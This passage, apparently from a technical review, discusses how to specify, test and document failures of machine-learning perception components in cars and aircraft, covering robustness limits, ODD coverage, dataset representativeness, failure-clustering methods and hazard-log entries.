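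The rules define a pedestrian by legs, arms and a torso, which are just as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A wire-frame model of the body helps, because an engineer can inspect it, but it too learns partly from examples. Invariants also need a limit. Enough snow will hide a pedestrian, so somebody has to decide how much snow the network must tolerate.

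### Using people as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, get that limit from experiments. Their rule is that a change to an image should not affect the model if it doesn't affect people. They turn the rule into a number in three steps:

1. They measure how much a change degrades an image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is Δv = 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing score of image quality that agrees well with human opinion. Changes that are invisible or improve the image count as 0.
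2. They alter photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and make 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether there was a car. Five people judged every image.
3. They sort the pairs by Δv and use a statistical test to find where people's accuracy drops below their accuracy on the originals.

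For frost, this point is Δv = 0.84, so the model must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to that limit as on the originals. A companion requirement concerns whether the model keeps its answer, right or wrong, so testing it needs no correct labels. Its limit for frost is 0.91. The limits differ widely between types of image change, with accuracy limits of 0.48 for colour jitter and 0.98 for defocus blur.

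None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failed clearly, such as one whose accuracy fell from 99.4% on the original images to 91.3% on images with altered contrast. Other failures were due as much to statistical uncertainty as to the model. The network ResNet50 scored 99.5% on clean images and 99.1% on noisy ones, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With that much uncertainty, it could have passed only by scoring about 1 point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which would require an accuracy above 100%.

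The rule compares the model only with itself, so a model that recognises a third of the cars both before and after the change will pass. Hu and colleagues illustrate the rule with such a case. Engineers therefore still need an absolute threshold, like those for lane centring. The scale suits noise, blur and lighting, but not a sign half hidden by a branch. The limits also depend on the kind of image. For frost, a set of low-resolution images gave a limit of 0.61 instead of 0.84.

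A 200-millisecond glance at a still photograph is a poor approximation of how a driver sees, because drivers watch a sign for several seconds and slow down in fog. This makes the standard too lenient in some cases. The standard also sets no requirement beyond the human limit, though a pedestrian in fog too thick for drivers to see through still needs protection.

### The BSI stop-sign case

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by BSI, combines a description of the inputs with a specified dataset. The network finds traffic signs in camera images for a self-driving car in the UK. The derivation starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins doesn't give the number, so readers can't check how it leads to the three requirements that the vehicle's engineers allocate to the network:

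- It detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It places stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

As worded, the false-alarm requirement permits a false alarm in up to 99% of frames. Hawkins probably means that the network should correctly report no sign in at least 99% of them.

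Instead of the three requirements, the network's developers get a single threshold, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector can reach that threshold and still violate a requirement. For example, one that finds 90% of stop signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90 but misses the 95% target. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the threshold against the three requirements, but doesn't give a justification.

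The robustness requirement is that the network reaches the same 0.90 across these conditions:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

The table implies 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires data for each "viable" one but doesn't list which are viable. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 sign classes, an average of about 1,200 per class. At that average, the stop sign would have fewer than one image per combination, even before the developers set aside a fifth of the images for internal tests. Most photographs presumably show ordinary weather, so a large share of the combinations would have no real image.

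Hawkins derives five data requirements and checks the dataset against each.

| Data requirement | How the case meets it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: images represent those from the car's camera | Another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the camera's position on the vehicle also matches |
| Relevance: only signs found on UK roads | German photographs, with signs that don't apply in the UK removed | Signs that appear in the UK but not in Germany |
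| Accuracy: each box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it | Trained labellers and random checks | How many errors the checks found |
| Balance: equal numbers of every UK sign | Wildlife warnings merged into one class, surplus speed-limit signs left out | Whether the 43 German classes cover the UK signs |
| Completeness: every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images added | How many images each combination has |

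The most obvious gap is that the photographs are German. Deleting irrelevant signs doesn't add British ones, and German signs mostly stand on the right of the road, while British ones stand on the left. The case is an illustration, so a real project might well record new images, but none of the five checks would require it to.

The developers had too few images of heavy rain, so they added artificial ones. They used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checked random samples of the AI's images. The people who prepared the verification data worked independently of the developers. They added images at the extremes of the table and difficult mixtures such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Like the developers, they altered existing images where real ones were unavailable. If both groups used the same rain generator, the network could learn to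 handle the generator's rain, pass the test and still fail in real rain.

For fog, Hawkins requires the network to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent driver. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The case includes no measurement of how well drivers see stop signs at that level, but an experiment like the one by Hu and colleagues could provide it.

Teams also set data requirements without calculating how they affect performance. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described teams that set requirements on sensors, data and annotation, which "somehow should influence the model accuracy". None of Hawkins's five requirements comes with an estimate of how much recall the network would lose if the data did not meet it.

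### Dividing the domain and counting coverage

The stop-sign table is a small example of dividing an ODD into partial domains. Engineers choose the attributes that matter, split each into levels and treat every combination of levels as a cell. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses three kinds of weather, three kinds of road and three times of day, which make 27 cells. It adds that ISO/PAS 8800 requires well-defined coverage of the domain but leaves the boundaries between levels to other standards or to expert judgement. With that discretion, a team can fill an empty cell by moving the line between low and medium fog, without taking any new pictures.

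The usual way to count coverage comes from software testing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. For the stop-sign table, assuming that every combination is valid, the numbers to cover are:

| Size of combination | Example | Number to cover |
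|---|---|---|
| One value | High fog | 21 |
| Two values | High fog, dark | 183 |
| Three values | High fog, dark, severe damage | 847 |
| All six values | One complete row of conditions | 1,728 |

One image contains 15 pairs of conditions, and about 20 well-chosen images can contain all 183, which would let a team report 100% pairwise coverage. That would be a respectable result for ordinary software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies of software in general in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find over 90% of failures, though it warns that a fault may need a larger combination. But a network that misses one stop sign in ten in dark fog would probably pass a test with a single image of dark fog, so coverage shows that the data includes a condition but gives little evidence of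 how well the network handles it.

Coverage also doesn't show whether conditions appear in realistic proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague with the opposite mixture measures 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs to every four cats, the classifier's accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but their samples didn't match the proportions the system would meet in use.

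EASA, the European aviation regulator, therefore asks for both properties. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that completeness means that the data span the combinations, which EASA expects applicants to show for pairs of parameters, and representativeness means that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the domain. EASA sets no numerical thresholds for representativeness, so Stefani and colleagues propose some. They compare the intended distribution P with the observed distribution Q, one parameter at a time, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

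D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Stefani and colleagues call a divergence below 0.05 "excellent" and one of 0.5 or more a "fail". These limits are too loose for rare conditions. Suppose 5% of driving is in fog but only 1% of the images show it. The divergence is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.01) = 0.04, which is "excellent" although fog is only a fifth as common in the images as in driving. With no fog images at all, and the probability of 10⁻⁶ that they assign to empty categories, the divergence is 0.49, which is "poor" but not a fail. Their process includes a completeness check afterwards, which would detect a complete absence of fog images but not a shortage of them.

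The two properties conflict because a representative dataset contains few of the rare cases that cause accidents. Salay and Czarnecki want high-risk inputs to appear more often than they do on the road. Teams can reconcile these aims by collecting extra images of rare conditions, measuring performance in each cell and weighting the results by how often each cell occurs. Wiesbrock's method provides the weights. Engineers describe the domain as a structured list of attributes and estimate how common each value is and how the values depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination. Dangerous cells, such as those with fog, still need their own requirements.

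Engineers can also use the division to plan data collection. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) compares the defined ODD with the recorded one, and the elements missing from the recordings determine what to record next.

### Data inside, at the edge of and outside the domain

A vehicle will meet conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD). *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) notes that the road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions a system may meet, which nobody can fully specify. The requirements therefore have to cover what happens at the ODD's boundary and outside it.

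*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, sorts data by their position relative to the operational design domain. The work involved NASA, Thales and Airbus and feeds into the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983. Its example is a component that works during take-off, at speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes at or above sea level.

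| Category | Example | What it means for requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | The model must meet its requirements here, on new data as well as training data |
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | The model must behave correctly; the system monitors extreme values |
| Feasible corner case: several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | The same as for edge cases |
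| Infeasible corner case: limits that can't occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways | Developers exclude it from training, and the model must not receive it |
| Outlier: outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 ft below sea level | The component must accept the input but keep it from the model, for example by switching to another function |
| Inlier: wrong data that look normal | An altitude of 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft | Developers keep it out of training; in flight, the system cross-checks independent inputs |
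| Novelty: apparently inside the domain, but only because its description omits a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Engineers must find the missing parameter, here air temperature |

An input's category depends on the level of the system. Take-off at Mach 0.1 and 0 feet is an edge case for the model but an ordinary case for the component, whose domain extends below sea level. A domain can also turn out to be too small. For example, heavy cargo aircraft may exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, in which case the engineers either exclude them or extend the domain.

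Novelty is the most troublesome category. In warm air the model responds to Mach 0.3 as if the speed were Mach 0.225, and the mistake can't be detected from its two inputs. Kaakai and colleagues concede that a monitor may be unable to detect such data, because engineers who knew which feature to monitor would already have included it in the domain. A range check on the output can catch some of the consequences. The stop-sign table has similar gaps. It has no row for dirt, so a photograph taken through a dirty windscreen on a clear day belongs in the cell for perfect conditions.

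*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that an ODD description that leaves out attributes of the real world must include assumptions about them. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the system should work when those attributes change.

### When the dataset serves as the specification

Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification because it has gaps. Testing often fails to reveal these gaps because developers commonly collect one set of images and set aside a random fifth for tests. If nobody photographed a pedestrian with an umbrella, the network can get a perfect score without being trained or tested on one.

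*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) extends this objection to carefully designed datasets. Filling categories such as "red cars on sunny days" with suitable pictures is quota sampling, which survey statisticians distrust. It gives reliable estimates only under strict assumptions, including near-random selection within each category. Photographers and search engines don't select at random, so Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that more images and more categories won't solve the problem. They cite classifiers that did much worse on new test images, even though researchers had collected these by the same process as the originals.

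The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the population it covers. This weakens Goldman and Tsotsos's argument that a billion images may not be enough when 10²⁰ are possible. The main difficulty is getting a random sample. They accept that this is sometimes possible, for example by taking every X-ray from one hospital over a year, provided that nobody generalises the results to other hospitals. Randomly chosen minutes from a test fleet's driving would similarly represent that fleet on those roads, though they would contain few rare events. Goldman and Tsotsos would rather assess how a model reaches its decisions, but an assessor can learn little about that by reading a file of weights.

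A more practical reply is to write the description of the domain before looking at the data. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) did this in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, for a car that must recognise pedestrians from 50 m away at British crossings in daylight. They compared their list with a public dataset from 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. The dataset had no fog, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets, nobody running and no pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. A random split of the same data would have exposed none of these missing categories. Most of the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 m. The detector they trained on this dataset had an average miss rate of 29%, and 47% for the smallest pedestrians they counted, those 50 to 75 pixels tall.

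Wiesbrock goes further and has testers model the domain and its probabilities independently of the developers. This answers the objection that the tests inherit the dataset's gaps, but not the one about selection within categories. Testers have to stop dividing the domain at some point and assume that the images within a cell are equally difficult, which Wiesbrock calls a "uniformity hypothesis". If the foggy images in a cell all come from one motorway, that assumption may be false even when the probability assigned to fog is correct.

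The description can itself have gaps, which recorded driving can help reveal. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage that other researchers introduced for automated vehicles. One measures how much of the domain the recordings cover, and the other how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenarios. A recording that fits no category shows that the catalogue is incomplete. This works only for differences that somebody has recorded and can recognise, so a recording made through a dirty windscreen would still be classed as clear weather.

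An engineer who knows that fog is missing from the data can record some foggy images or exclude fog from the domain, as Kaakai and colleagues exclude take-offs below sea level. If nobody has thought of a condition, it will probably first show up as a batch of errors in testing or on the road, and somebody then has to work out what the failed images have in common.

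## Turning errors into described failure modes

One network under development for cars uses an image of the driver's eye to estimate where the driver is looking. In a test, it got 5,371 of 132,630 images wrong. The engineers who design the rest of the car can do little with those images alone. They need each failure mode described in a sentence that gives a condition, a wrong output and a frequency, for example how often the network reports the wrong direction when the eyelid covers most of the pupil.

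ISO/PAS 8800 requires a document that lists the AI system's "known insufficiencies", each with the part of the input space where it occurs. Hawkins explains that developers must tell the engineers of the surrounding system if the AI system doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them in only part of its input space. Those engineers can then take countermeasures. The BSI stop-sign case mentions the document but doesn't fill it in. An obvious entry, based on its test results, would be that the model reaches the required score only up to a haze level of 0.5.

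That entry is easy to write because the testers varied the haze on purpose. With ordinary test images, somebody first has to find out which property the failures share.

### Grouping failed images

Engineers usually look through all the failed images, which is slow, and they can overlook a cause that affects only a few. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called HUDD that sorts the images into groups before engineers inspect them. The researchers developed it with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors. The grouping relies on the assumption that images that fail for the same reason produce similar heatmaps, which record how much each neuron contributed to the output.

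To compute a heatmap, HUDD starts with the score of the network's answer and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. In a simple layer, neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢ · wᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼ · wⱼₖ⁺) · Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the next layer, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢₖ⁺ is the weight between the two neurons, or zero if that weight is negative. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The grouping then takes four steps:

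1. HUDD computes a heatmap of every layer for every failed image and scales the values to between 0 and 1.
2. It measures the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps.
3. It starts with each image in a group of its own and keeps merging the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. It chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
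4. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.

An engineer then looks at a few images from each group. Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks and assumed the engineer would look at five images per group.

| Network's task | Failed images | Groups | Share to inspect | Groups that match a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 13 of 15 |
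| Eyes open or closed | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | Not assessed |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | Not assessed |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | Not assessed |

(The paper counts 16 groups for gaze direction in one place and 15 in another.)

The last column comes from networks tested on simulated images whose simulator settings were recorded. The team listed in advance the settings likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A group matched if one of these settings varied at most half as much within the group as among all failures, and if its average within the group was near a risky value. The second condition is weak for gaze angles. Half of all possible angles meet it, because the class borders are 45° apart and "near" means within a quarter of that distance.

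Some of the groups are more convincing than the score, and an engineer could act on what they show. One contained eyes looking straight ahead, a class the designers had forgotten to define. Two head-pose groups didn't match any listed setting, but their faces showed white teeth, which no training image did.

HUDD also uses the groups to choose new images for retraining. Retraining on these images raised the head-pose network's accuracy from 44% to 68%, but retraining without HUDD's selection raised it to 67%. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better of two simpler methods by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so the groups are more useful for explaining failures than for fixing them.

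*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) describes a second method, SAFE, which does not use the tested network's internals. SAFE passes each failed image through VGG16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and uses VGG16's features in place of heatmaps. It then compresses the features and looks for dense regions with the DBSCAN clustering algorithm. Engineers don't have to adapt a heatmap tool to their own network, but the features reflect what an image looks like, which may have little to do with why the tested network failed.

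DBSCAN also discards isolated points as noise. In one example, ten failed images show an eye in an unusual position. They form a group if the minimum group size is ten or less, and otherwise they mostly drop out of the results. SAFE sets this minimum automatically, rarely above ten, but it could still miss a cause with only three failed images. A safety engineer should therefore look at the discarded images too.

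Both methods compare failures only with other failures. If every image in a group shows a head turned to the left, the network may still handle most left-turned heads correctly.

### Deriving rules with a simulator

SEDE adds the missing comparison with images that the network gets right. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, start from HUDD's groups of real photographs and use a simulator to produce similar faces with known settings. For each group, SEDE runs three genetic searches, which repeatedly alter and recombine the settings and keep the best results:

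1. The first search produces varied images whose heatmaps fall within the group.
2. The second looks for a failing image close to each of these.
3. The third looks for a passing image as close as possible to each failing one.

A rule-learning algorithm called PART then finds the settings that separate failing from passing images. In the paper's example, it produces five rules, which together mean that the network fails if the person turns their head more than 50° to their left, or more than 13° while tilting it by over 60°. Engineers can estimate how often drivers do this, which they could not do from the images alone.

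PART ignores any setting whose range is the same for failing and passing images, so SEDE adds those ranges afterwards. In the example, this adds the condition that the person looks up by more than 10°. That condition describes the region SEDE searched, so an engineer shouldn't read it as a cause of the failures.

To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new simulated images within each rule's ranges and compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 500 random simulated images.

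| Network | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy within the rules' ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

The difference was statistically significant for 25 of 26 groups. This is much stronger evidence than HUDD's, because the rules predict failures in images that weren't used to derive them. However, the evaluation tested the rules only on simulated images, not on new photographs. For the head-pose networks, all the real test photographs showed the same person, so some groups may reflect that person's face.

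SEDE also depends on what the simulator can render. Five of the original 31 groups got no rule, one of them possibly because the people in it wore jewellery, which the simulator can't produce. The method is slow, since one image takes 20 or 100 seconds to generate and the searches ran for up to 200 hours.

### Searching for slices

Many teams have no simulator that matches their photographs, but they can search the test set for weak slices. A slice is a subset whose images share a describable property, such as a partly hidden pedestrian, and it is weak if the model's error rate on it is clearly above average. If slices did not need a shared property, a team could collect all the failed images and call them a slice with an error rate of 100%.

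*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) takes the properties from the operational design domain (ODD). CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels every pedestrian with attributes such as age, clothing colour and degree of occlusion, which produces a table with one row per pedestrian. The search algorithm SliceLine then ranks slices of the table, each defined by a combination of attributes, by error rate and size. The slices need no further interpretation, and their conditions are already in the form that the "known insufficiencies" document requires.

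Fixed attributes can't express every condition, though. "Bicycle" and "occluded" don't reveal that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a study from Apple, therefore search with whole phrases. A language model proposes phrases from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night", and from captions of the test images. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then answers whether each phrase fits each object. Its raw scores for "yes" and "no" give a matching score between 0 and 1:

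c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, then c = 0.88. GH-ESD keeps a phrase if errors become more frequent as c rises. To test this, it discards objects with c below 0.5, sorts the rest, fits a line to each stretch of neighbouring objects and checks whether the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In a short stretch, a few chance errors can produce a steep slope. A variant based on rank correlation also requires statistical significance and performed about equally well, so it is the better choice for safety work.

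For the evaluation, three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 failure descriptions. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these descriptions and to a similar set for image segmentation. On average, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for a description belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2, a rival method that combines attributes. GH-ESD produced 102 slices, 74% of which corresponded to a known failure, while HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36% did.

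Two features of the evaluation favour the method. Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, so the benchmark lacks the unexplained errors that are common in real test reports. The language model that wrote the phrases also judged whether they matched the researchers' descriptions. The difference between 102 and 3,666 slices still matters, because an engineer can read 102 phrases and a longer list contains more false alarms.

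### One slice in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a detector missed 2,000 of 20,000 pedestrians in a test, or 10%. A search showed that it missed 22 of the 100 pedestrians who stood partly behind a parked van at dusk.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in the slice | 22 / 100 | 22%, or 2.2 times the average |
| Share of all pedestrians | 100 / 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Share of all misses | 22 / 2,000 | 1.1% |
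| Gain in overall recall if the slice were average | (22 − 10) / 20,000 | 0.06 percentage points |

The last row explains why developers who watch only overall recall would never notice the problem.

A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty about the true miss rate. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.22, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 15% to 31%. This assumes the 100 pedestrians are independent samples. If they are ten people in ten video frames each, the interval should be much wider.

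Even the lower end of the interval is above 10%, but the interval isn't adjusted for the number of slices examined. The binomial formula gives a probability of about 0.0003 that a random group of 100 pedestrians contains 22 or more misses. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this probability by the number of slices examined. For 102 slices the result is 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.05. For 3,666 slices it is 1.1, so we would expect a search of that size to find about one slice this bad by chance, even if vans and dusk made no difference.

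The search also inflates the miss rate, because it picks out the slices that happened to do worst. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups in which a classifier performs unusually, deals with both problems by searching one part of the data and testing the resulting subgroups on the other. In the test, it compares each subgroup with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. It then applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported subgroups and is usually less strict than Bonferroni.

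Suppose the detector misses 17 of 100 pedestrians partly behind a parked van at dusk in fresh images. If it misses 10% of all pedestrians, a random group of 100 would include 17 or more misses only 2% of the time. The team doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons if it tests only this slice. The entry in the document could then read: "The detector misses 17% of pedestrians partly behind a parked van at dusk (95% interval 11% to 26%), against 10% of all pedestrians." The severity of the consequences belongs in the hazard log.

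Wrong labels distort the figure too. Say only 80% of the pedestrians labelled as standing behind a van really are, and the rest have the average miss rate of 10%. If the observed miss rate is 22%, then 0.8 · x + 0.2 · 10% = 22%, so the true rate x is 25%. Gannamaneni and colleagues build a more general version of this correction into their search. It assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's errors, but their experiments showed that this isn't always true. Darkness and occlusion make pedestrians harder to label and can easily make them harder to detect.

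### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

If a method groups images without describing what they have in common, a person has to write the description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The researchers showed 15 participants 40 slices from two discovery algorithms and asked them to describe where an object detector underperformed. For comparison, participants also saw random selections of failed images. The researchers then checked 180 descriptions by collecting up to 40 matching images for each and measuring the detector's accuracy on them.

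Participants wrote correct descriptions more often with the algorithms' slices than with random failures. But whether a description was correct had no significant association with how many of the slice's images it matched. Participants also often described the same slice differently. So a team that sees snow in 18 of 20 failed images may report a weakness in snow that doesn't exist, and spend its budget on winter test drives. HUDD's evaluation has the same problem, since it mostly measures how similar the images in a group are.

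A description can also predict failures correctly without naming their cause. If most of the vans in the example stood in one poorly lit street, darkness may be the cause, and the detector may perform well with vans under street lamps. The entry would then be accurate for the test set but misleading elsewhere. *FailureAtlas* (2025) lists the difficulty of isolating causes as a weakness of slice discovery on fixed datasets. It studies image generators, for which testers can write new prompts that differ in a single attribute. Testers of a pedestrian detector would need a simulator or edited photographs to remove the van without changing the street.

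Retraining offers indirect evidence about causes. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with more weight on images in the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images reached only 28.6. But the weighted run also used a learning rate five times as high, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the slice.

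The true cause may also be missing from the list of attributes. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which compares language models, notes that early slice-finding methods worked only if the relevant category was in the metadata. Nobody had listed visible teeth as an attribute for the head-pose network, so a search over head angle and lighting could not have found that cause. Free-form phrases reduce this problem, but they rely heavily on the language model's general knowledge. In GH-ESD, phrases from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, phrases from the captions alone scored 0.21, and both together scored 0.73.

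### What a network's internals add

So far, reading a network's internals has mainly helped to group failures and locate them inside the model. HUDD uses heatmaps to group failures, but a person still has to describe each group. SEDE's rules describe the simulator's settings and the network's outputs, and don't come from the network's weights. Gannamaneni and colleagues add that methods for explaining single outputs don't reveal systematic weaknesses and may themselves be unreliable.

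A more ambitious attempt concerns vision-language models that must notice when a harmless request and a harmless image are dangerous together. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ only in one small region, which makes one image unsafe. They also asked a question to test whether the models perceived the difference. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged the unsafe image safe, it still answered the perception question correctly.

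A second question is enough to separate two failure modes, without access to the model's internals. The two call for different remedies, since a sharper camera won't help a model that already perceives the danger. Tracing the internals also shows where the failure occurs. Information about the hazard fails to pass from the image to the text that follows it, and the model's final internal state moves too little in the direction that corresponds to an "unsafe" verdict. Developers could use this to repair the model, but the engineers of the surrounding system would still need tests to establish when the failure occurs and how often.

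### Failures that nobody has triggered

All these methods start from errors, so they can't group or describe failures under a condition that is absent from the test set. Some researchers search for new errors instead. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning to find questions that a vision-language model answers wrongly. As training proceeds, the questions concern finer details and combine more skills. This can expose weaknesses that human testers overlook, but the search stays within a given data distribution, so it won't show how the model performs in fog if that distribution contains none.

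Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss failures that are rare in the data, and that their list of phrases may be incomplete. Their system could not confirm "cars occluded severely by trees" as a failure because the test set had too few examples. A safety team should collect more pictures of cars behind trees, since a handful of examples does not show that the detector finds them.

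## Recording model failures in hazard analyses and hazard logs

A hazard log entry for a model failure needs to describe the failure, such as a detector missing 17% of pedestrians who are partly behind parked vans at dusk. Its readers also want to know what the car does after a miss, how bad the outcome is, how often it happens and what prevents it. The table below compares two illustrative entries, one for this failure and one for a hardware fault in the same camera system.

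| Field | Loose camera connector | Detector at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detect pedestrians in the car's path | The same |
| Failure condition | No image | No report of a pedestrian partly behind a parked van at dusk |
| Cause | Vibration loosens the connector | Not established; perhaps low contrast, perhaps too few such training images |
| Effect | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | The same |
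| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Likelihood | 10⁻⁷ per hour, from the supplier's failure records | 17% of such pedestrians (95% interval 11% to 26%) |
| Control | Software notices the missing image and stops the car | The car slows down beside parked vans at dusk |
| Verification | Pull out the connector on a test bench | Test on new images; drive past dummies at dusk |

The function, effect and severity fields are easy to fill in because they describe the car and the street. A collision causes the same injuries whether a faulty connector or a neural network led to it.

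The failure condition takes more care, because aviation engineers distinguish loss of a function from malfunction. A network's failures are mostly malfunctions, in which it keeps delivering outputs and nothing downstream appears to have failed. In the analysis of the aircraft braking system with the No Entry signs, Pai corrects the original analysts, who had treated a missing alert as loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing while all the equipment is available. The distinction affects the choice of control, because a monitor that checks whether the component is running will not detect a missed sign.

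"Not established" is the more honest entry in the cause field until somebody has tested an explanation, for instance by retraining the model. Engineers are tempted to write "insufficient training data" instead, but that is true of every network and hard to refute.

The 17% is a share of pedestrians, while the connector's figure is a rate per hour, so the 17% must be converted before it goes in the likelihood field. Suppose the car passes one such pedestrian in 50 hours of driving, and one in 1,000 of them steps out in front of it. The rate of dangerous misses is then 0.17 × 1/50 × 1/1,000, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The 0.17 comes from testing the model, but the other two factors come from traffic data and change if the manufacturer sells the car in another city.

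Controls can also keep a model's errors from affecting the rest of the system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, a 2022 paper, counts a model's error as a safety-related failure only if it can still make the system act unsafely after post-processing. By that definition, a missed detection that the tracker compensates for does not belong in the hazard log, but the log has to name the tracker as a control. Retraining is a more awkward control because it can change the network's behaviour on any input, so engineers have to remeasure the likelihood in every other entry.

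### Catastrophic entries for a runway network

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) filled in hazard records for a network that helps to steer an aircraft. They work for GE companies, and the FAA sponsored the study. The hypothetical system uses three cameras on the aircraft's nose and wings to keep the nose on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Each camera feeds a perception subsystem, in which an input filter rejects unusual images and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the three results, and an autopilot steers. Paul and colleagues assumed DAL A, a level that the first issue of ED-324 will exclude, to make the exercise demanding.

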